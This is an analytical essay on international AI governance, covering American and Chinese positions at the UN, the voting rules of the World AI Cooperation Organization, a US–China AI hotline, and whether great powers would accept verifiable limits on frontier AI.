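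In September 2024 the United States also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is binding, but it excludes national security and lets each country choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in 2026 that no country had ratified it.

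The Biden administration gave up little by making these commitments, because it had helped write the texts and none of them let foreigners inspect American companies. The commitments show that it was willing to discuss AI in international bodies, but not that it would have accepted international inspectors.

President Trump's administration took a different approach from the start. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. But on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the United States let the resolution pass by consensus, though it could have demanded a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that at the same meeting the United States cast the only vote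 against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Fear of isolation was therefore probably not why it didn't demand a vote on the AI resolution.

A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China and most American allies voted in favour.

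### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can come from the same country, so neither the United States nor China can fill the panel with its own scientists. The experts assess published research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and write a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue, first held in July 2026, is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy and try to build agreement. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules. Magliveras adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

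The United States voted against this panel even though it has less authority than the Human Rights Committee, which at least judges particular governments. The panel's authority therefore does not explain the vote. The Trump administration may fear that the panel is a first step toward global governance. *A global scheme for AI*, in The Irish Times, reports that Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Or the administration may expect the experts to describe dangers that would strengthen the case for regulation, which it also opposes at home. General hostility to UN expertise may also be enough to explain the vote, since the administration had decided in January 2026 to leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, another scientific body with no power over anyone.

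A change of president explains much of the difference between 2024 and 2026, since the UN's voting rules stayed the same. It does not explain why Trump's officials accepted the panel in August 2025 but voted against its members six months later. They may have paid little attention to the first decision, or thought then that the panel was harmless.

### The American statements of 2026

American officials stated their position more fully in 2026. On 25 June the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, spoke in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance", whether in the United Nations or in China's new organisation. The United States presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity as an alternative,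 which Landau said more than 20 countries supported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who introduced the declaration, argued that governments should stop focusing mainly on restricting AI.

On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming and dismissed both. The next day Kratsios was more careful at the Security Council, saying that the United States supported international dialogue on new technologies but that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". According to the American technology news site MeriTalk, he thinks Americans' elected representatives should regulate AI for Americans, and other governments should do the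 same for their own people.

Kratsios, like Lodge in 1919, objects to who would decide, so his argument would apply equally to a strict global regulator and a lenient one. Trump objects partly to the content of the rules, because he thinks the dangers are exaggerated and does not want to "stifle growth". If he is right about the dangers, even a regulator that the United States controlled would have little to do. The two objections are hard to separate because nobody has offered Washington a body that it would direct and that would also restrict AI.

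Trump gave a third reason after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that week, telling reporters that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". This fits two of the explanations for resistance. A country with a large lead can do well without cooperating, and sharing information might help its rival more than itself. But Trump was talking about cooperation with China, and his reasoning applies less well to a panel that reads published research.

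Trump's 2025 proposal to enforce the biological weapons ban with an AI verification system is consistent with these statements, because it would use AI to check other activities without making AI itself subject to checks.

### China's support for rules made at the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position at the Security Council's September meeting. He said the UN had an important role in balancing AI's potential with its dangers and called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". In the General Assembly's August 2025 debate, Iraq had spoken for China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. It asked for developing countries to have a full part in AI governance and stressed the principle of sovereignty.

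China gives up little by supporting the UN on these terms. It can block any rule it dislikes if governments decide by consensus, and it has wide support in the General Assembly if they vote. The position also wins it goodwill among countries that worry about a few American companies dominating the technology. China may also sincerely believe in the policy. But it did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call for control of frontier AI, which mentioned verification, and its reasons are unclear.

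China supports the UN's bodies, but that does not establish whether it would let outsiders inspect its own AI companies. No international AI inspectorate exists yet, so neither China nor the United States has had to accept or refuse one. The closest precedents, which come from other fields, are mixed. China accepts chemical weapons inspectors, but at the Copenhagen climate conference it refused outside verification of measures it paid for itself.

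Domestic politics also makes foreign inspection hard for China to accept. Xi says that AI must stay under human control, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets as control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. Foreign inspectors who found a Chinese model unsafe would be contradicting the authorities responsible for it. China could accept common standards much more easily if its own regulators judged whether Chinese companies met them.

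### How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

China has also created a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, 38 countries had signed, but the United States had not.

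The organisation has a Council, where every member has a seat, and a Secretariat. Magliveras, who has gone through the agreement article by article, writes that the organisation is meant to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to bring AI governance closer to the UN's own process. It deals only with civilian AI. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting or punishing members.

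Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. The Council may also take their level of development into account. The organisation can earn money from its projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort its purposes.

The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. It tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The table shows what this means when nobody abstains.

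| Members | Attending | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (quorum) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 (quorum) | 14 | 7 |
| 29 | 29 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 (quorum) | 18 | 9 |
| 38 | 38 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members and one vote with three. But two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes are needed in the first case, and two-thirds of two is 1.3, so two are needed in the second. His wider worry, that a tiny organisation could act in the name of a large one, still holds, since two countries could decide everything. If members who abstain do not count as voting, as is usual, abstentions would lower these numbers. With five of 20 members abstaining, ten votes would carry a proposal.

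The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, making China the first of the 38 founding members to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but this may be only the date of the Russian decree. It is unclear whether a third country had ratified the agreement by then.

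### China's influence without a veto

If Magliveras describes the agreement correctly, China has no formal veto. If only three members were present, the other two could outvote it, and if all 38 were present, it would need 12 allies to block a proposal. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, by contrast, China kept enough votes to block the most important decisions alone.

The most likely reason is that losing a vote in the new organisation would do China little harm. In the simple model of joining, the possible loss *L* is small, so China can tolerate some risk of being outvoted. Magliveras raises the possibility of the Council one day adopting legally binding principles without a new treaty. China would then have more to lose, though like any member it could leave with a year's notice.

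China also has the kind of informal control that the United States has at the IMF. The headquarters are in Shanghai, so China decides who gets a visa. Its government keeps the official copy of the agreement and receives the ratifications. China proposed the organisation, and it can offer the other members benefits. Chatham House describes plans for about 5,000 training places, through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Chinese companies also publish powerful models that anyone can download and modify. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of these models, came out just before the Shanghai conference and costs much less to run than the leading American models. A government that depends on Chinese models and training has a reason not to vote against China, even though its vote counts as much as China's.

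This influence has limits. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restricting downloads would weaken one of China's main attractions for the organisation's members. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing wants many more members, mostly from developing countries. Each new member would slightly reduce the weight of China's vote, and some of the larger ones, such as Brazil and Indonesia, have interests of their own.

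Members can also deal with both sides. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before it signed China's agreement in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan was then the only one of the 25 Pax Silica signatories also in the Chinese organisation. The small overlap suggests that most governments either felt they had to choose or already preferred one side.

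The two groupings make it harder to describe China simply as the supporter of multilateral institutions and the United States as their opponent, because each country leads a group made up mostly of friendly countries. Fu Cong criticised Pax Silica at the Security Council as one of the "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides. China's organisation is open to any state whose application the Council approves, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended its launch. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* quotes him as calling it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. China's organisation therefore has a better claim to be multilateral in form, but it has not yet had to make a decision that China opposed.

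### The vote of 25 November 2026

In November Russia submitted a draft resolution on the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it also opposed letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and called for wider access for developing countries. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

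The committee approved the draft on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release. Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November, and Russian reports give 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States voted against, as did the European Union's members, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

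This vote is not a clear case of great-power resistance, because two of the three great powers voted yes and most of the countries that voted no are not great powers. Norway had launched the call for control of frontier AI only two months earlier, and EU countries had welcomed the panel in 2025. These countries objected mainly to how the draft dealt with the UN's work. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Some of these governments probably also disliked voting for a Russian text while Russia was at war with Ukraine.

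The United States had a different objection, which concerned the draft's content. It said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally. Its vote is also weak evidence because it opposed so much else that day. It was one of three countries to vote against a text on trade and development, and it refused to support another on sand and dust storms because that text mentioned meetings in Tehran.

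The supporters also disagreed among themselves. Mexico voted yes but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

Russia supports UN discussion of civilian AI, where American companies are far ahead of its own, but opposes it for weapons, where Russia has more to lose. In 2024 the UN committee that deals with disarmament approved a draft on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The draft encouraged governments to consider the risks and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia also leaves military AI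 out of its own draft.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other directly. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi went a little further at their summit in September 2026. They agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk AI incidents. Axios reported that they also agreed on a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American announcement called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term Trump had just asked the world to adopt, while Reuters reported that China's statement called the technology artificial intelligence. Trump played down the subject afterwards, saying that the two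 leaders had not spent much time on it. He and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November.

Guterres had made a more ambitious request in his speech to the General Assembly that week, calling on the two countries to talk about AI as the United States and the Soviet Union had talked about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

Like the early nuclear agreements, the hotline gives no third country a vote and lets no outside body judge either side. Each government can take part without giving up any decision, which probably explains why Trump accepted it in the same week that he rejected global control of AI. This also limits the hotline, because if an American or Chinese company loses control of a dangerous system, the other country will get a warning through it only if the company's own government knows about the incident and chooses to report it.

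## Does the record predict refusal of AI organisations?

The hotline between Washington and Beijing leaves open whether either government would let an outside body restrain its own AI companies. Nobody has formally asked them, so any answer rests partly on how great powers treated earlier institutions. The argument from that record has four premises:

1. Great powers have refused or weakened international bodies whose adverse decisions they could not block.
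2. Their lack of control was a main cause.
3. A body able to restrain frontier AI would need to make decisions of this kind.
4. AI resembles the earlier cases in the features that caused the resistance.

The conclusion is that great powers will refuse such a body or insist on being able to block it.

An argument can be weak even if each of its four premises is plausible. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). But the conclusion could be right even if a premise is wrong, because a great power might refuse to join an AI body over its cost alone. An objection to a premise therefore changes the forecast only if it also makes acceptance more likely.

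### What great powers refused

The United States stayed out of the League of Nations and the International Criminal Court, and it helped stop a shipping charge that a majority could have imposed on it. China ignored the ruling on the South China Sea, and Russia prosecuted judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president.

An early example from AI is the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed in 2017 and some people expected to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, the first Trump administration demanded a clause that confined the partnership to applying AI and existing principles rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". For at least three years, the partnership's steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study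 governance. Bryson was one of those experts, so the account is first-hand but comes from a frustrated participant. The partnership had no power over anyone, so the administration was probably worried about what it might become.

Great powers have accepted outside authority over trade, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, which is the most serious objection to the premise that they resist institutions they do not control. In these cases, though, they could tolerate even the worst likely decision. Chemical weapons inspection is the closest of the three to what an AI body would do, and there the US Congress let the president refuse inspections.

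Great powers have usually refused, weakened or defied bodies that could, without their consent, make decisions against their interests about their security or the conduct of their leaders and soldiers. A body that could order a halt to training frontier models would probably fall into this group, because the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of national power. Nobody can put a percentage on how often great powers resist such bodies, because governments seldom propose institutions that they expect a great power to reject.

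### Whether lack of control was the cause

Nearly every refusal has another explanation that might have been enough on its own. American senators objected to Kyoto because of its cost and its exemption for developing countries. In 1946 Stalin was already building a bomb, and the American and Soviet governments did not trust each other. Domestic politics also damaged the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how debate over the plan got mixed up with a fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic industry. Republicans who sided with the military in that fight tended to side with it against international control too. Scientists who favoured international control had to spend much of their time lobbying on the domestic law.

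The best evidence that control mattered comes from cases where the rule stayed much the same and only the decision-maker changed, as in Lodge's reservation on domestic questions. Similarly, the United States backed the Security Council's temporary criminal courts for Yugoslavia and Rwanda but opposed a permanent court that could act without the Council's permission. This comparison is imperfect because the temporary courts were also much less likely to try Americans.

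The effect of lacking control is hard to separate from the effects of distrust and potential harm. A government that expects fair decisions has less need of a veto, and in the simple model of joining, lack of control also matters little if *L*, the damage from a harmful decision, is small. It is therefore safer to say that lack of control contributed to many refusals than that it was the main cause of most.

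This weakens the explanation more than the forecast, because cost, distrust and domestic politics would affect an AI body as well. If those factors explain much of the resistance in the earlier cases, a veto might not be enough to persuade the United States or China to join. The United States left the Paris Agreement even though it was free to choose its own target.

### Whether two countries could check each other

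A body that could stop American or Chinese companies against their government's will would need authority that neither government could block. But states could also agree to restrain AI without creating such a body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes a treaty with its own inspectorate from an agreement between two states, which might let each check the other, as the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow did.

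*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how long such an agreement might last. Two countries, one six months behind the other, stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development, so each needs to discover cheating while it still has time to respond. The less time it has, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. The agreement can last only while the necessary monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from the pause.

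The time to respond shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. If the lagging country cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. If it cheated after two years, it would have 16 times as much computing power and need only 5.74 months, although the gap in ability had not changed. The agreement stops being worthwhile once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

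| Assumption | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

None of these comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Closely matched rivals would have even more trouble. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, at the start it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

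Gan assumed the gains and costs, so the dates are only illustrative. The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspectors will learn military secrets. Including it would make agreement harder. A limit on new chips would probably make a pause last longer, but someone would then have to inspect chip factories too.

Satellites and spies might not be enough to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis suggesting that a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips can be detected. The draft treaty on superintelligence would make countries declare any group of more than 16 such chips, a threshold 625 times lower. Smaller facilities may be detectable too, but the gap suggests that a strict limit would need inspectors on the ground. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that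 physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues would also use intelligence services, and point to a 1949 American law that lets up to a hundred defectors a year settle in the country with their families.

*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could arise before the technical limits matter, and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, argues that extreme shared risks can lead rivals to cooperate, but that a state may refuse limits if it cannot trust its rival to keep them.

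The third premise is therefore true of a body meant to overrule a great power, but not of every way to restrain frontier AI. Reciprocal checks work only while both governments want the agreement, as Russia showed when it suspended New START. They also leave out every other country. The United States and China would probably want rules for the rest of the world too, much as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

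### How closely AI resembles the earlier cases

Researchers compare AI with nuclear technology more often than with most other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those are critical of the idea. They raise some of the objections Belfield tried to answer, such as the difficulty of monitoring software. They also note that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that private companies play a large part in developing it.

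Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, raised an early technical objection that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software. They therefore preferred an expert body like the climate panel. Backovsky and Bryson reply that computing also has physical needs, including chips, buildings and energy, and American export controls on chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Their reply is convincing for training the largest models but less so for a finished model, which people can copy.

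Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She finds that researchers use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed and to make bold proposals respectable, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but precedent can support a forecast of refusal only if AI resembles the earlier cases in whatever caused the resistance. Her review also covers only works that draw recommendations from the nuclear case, so we cannot tell from it how many researchers think the comparison is useless.

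Most of the differences in this table come from Zaidi and Dafoe. The last column is a judgement about how each difference would affect a great power's willingness to accept outside authority.

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | Frontier AI | Effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Unclear |
| Civilian value | Uncertain | Already large | More |
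| Checking | Tests and materials are easier to trace | Software is easy to copy, and chips have many uses | More |
| Value of further progress | Levels off once a country can always strike back | No obvious limit | More |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Disputed forecasts and smaller incidents | More |
| Danger to the leading country | Mainly from a rival's weapons | Also from its own systems | Less |

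Private development of AI could make governments more or less likely to refuse an AI organisation. Companies can lobby against a treaty, but a government that restrains a company gives up less than one that closes its own weapons programme. Some executives might welcome a common limit. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

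AI's strategic value has no obvious limit, which probably matters more. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little, so both could accept a cap on their numbers. A country that leads in AI may fear that by stopping it would lose an advantage that would otherwise keep growing.

Most of these differences make refusal more likely. The difficulty of monitoring AI, which critics cite when they reject the nuclear comparison, is another reason to expect refusal. The main exception is the danger AI poses to the leading country itself. If that country's own systems could escape its control, it would gain from a pause even if it was winning the race, which is why both countries gain from cooperation in Gan's model. AI is similar in this way to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which harmed Americans no matter who made them.

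The comparison with ozone is only partly encouraging. DuPont expected to find substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody has a substitute for frontier AI. The United States could also reduce the danger from American AI systems by regulating its own companies, and would need other countries' cooperation only to reduce the danger from their systems.

Much also depends on what leaders believe. Finke suggests that governments would care less about sovereignty if they feared AI more, and compares this to the fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Such fear helped produce the IAEA's inspections, but the great powers, which feared nuclear war most, exempted their own arsenals from them.

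### Whether to wait for a crisis

If the great powers do not yet want an agreement, designing institutions now may be wasted effort. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that bodies designed before governments' interests align will nearly always fail. The United States can regulate AI at home and wants little from other countries on the subject, and neither it nor China wants outsiders near its most valuable models. Treaties also take years, during which governments change their minds about what AI is and reopen earlier compromises. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law and nearly failed once AI became politically important. But the Act did pass, so the example shows only that late changes are dangerous.

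Leicht expects narrow deals, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 addressed one danger from one country, and the United States, China and Russia all backed it. Neither agreement put a great power under outside inspection, since the naval treaty had no inspectors and the Iran deal sent them to Iran.

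Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that most governments barely understood how important AI was, but by September 2026 the Security Council was debating AI and leaders of 20 countries were calling for control of frontier models. The American and Chinese objections he describes have changed much less.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, take a similar view of the present but expect more from a crisis. They argue that a disaster, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or the loss of control over a system, could briefly make doing nothing worse than cooperating. Lasting rules are most likely to follow if the cause is clear and all the major powers suffer about equally. It also helps if people trust the relevant experts and suitable institutions already exist.

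The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions. Banks failed in every major economy at once, central banks already had the staff and powers to act, and governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, the IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate safety agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. COVID-19 also hit every country, but governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate them.

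On this view, the outcome of a crisis depends on preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the American-led draft of the 2016 amendment on HFCs was ready years before countries adopted it. They recommend drafting treaties in advance in separable parts, giving national AI safety institutes formal roles in an emergency, and setting up direct lines between governments. The United States and China agreed on a hotline six months after the paper appeared, so some preparation is possible even while they compete.

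Leicht reaches a similar position. He wants short, modular proposals ready "in the drawer" because leaders in a hurry make bad agreements, and he cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to build institutions in advance or only draft texts.

The historical cases give more reason to prepare in advance than to hope that a crisis would make great powers accept outside authority. The Financial Stability Board, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, cannot give orders to governments, and national regulators apply the banking rules that followed. The atomic bombings of 1945 were a greater shock than the financial crisis, and the international control plan that followed still failed, partly because only the United States had the bomb. An AI disaster might be just as one-sided. If a Chinese system caused it, the United States would probably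 demand controls on China before accepting any itself.

Hatz describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, a crisis would help most by showing the United States and China that they face the same danger, and the first rules to follow might mainly restrict everyone else.

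### The strongest forecast

Suppose that in the next few years governments propose a body that could order American or Chinese companies to stop training a model, by a vote that neither country could block. Both countries will probably either refuse to join or weaken the proposal until they can block the body's decisions, claim an exemption or leave easily. This forecast depends less on any single cause than the original argument does, because cost, distrust, domestic politics and the wish for control each give them a reason to respond this way.

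The record does not support the broader forecast that the United States and China will reject every limit on frontier AI. They could accept reciprocal checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, or write rules that bind other countries more tightly than themselves. Even the narrower forecast would become doubtful if both governments came to believe that their own systems endangered them and that each could verify the other had stopped. The best evidence against it would be if either government agreed to let foreign inspectors into its leading companies' data centres on a majority vote, with no right to refuse.
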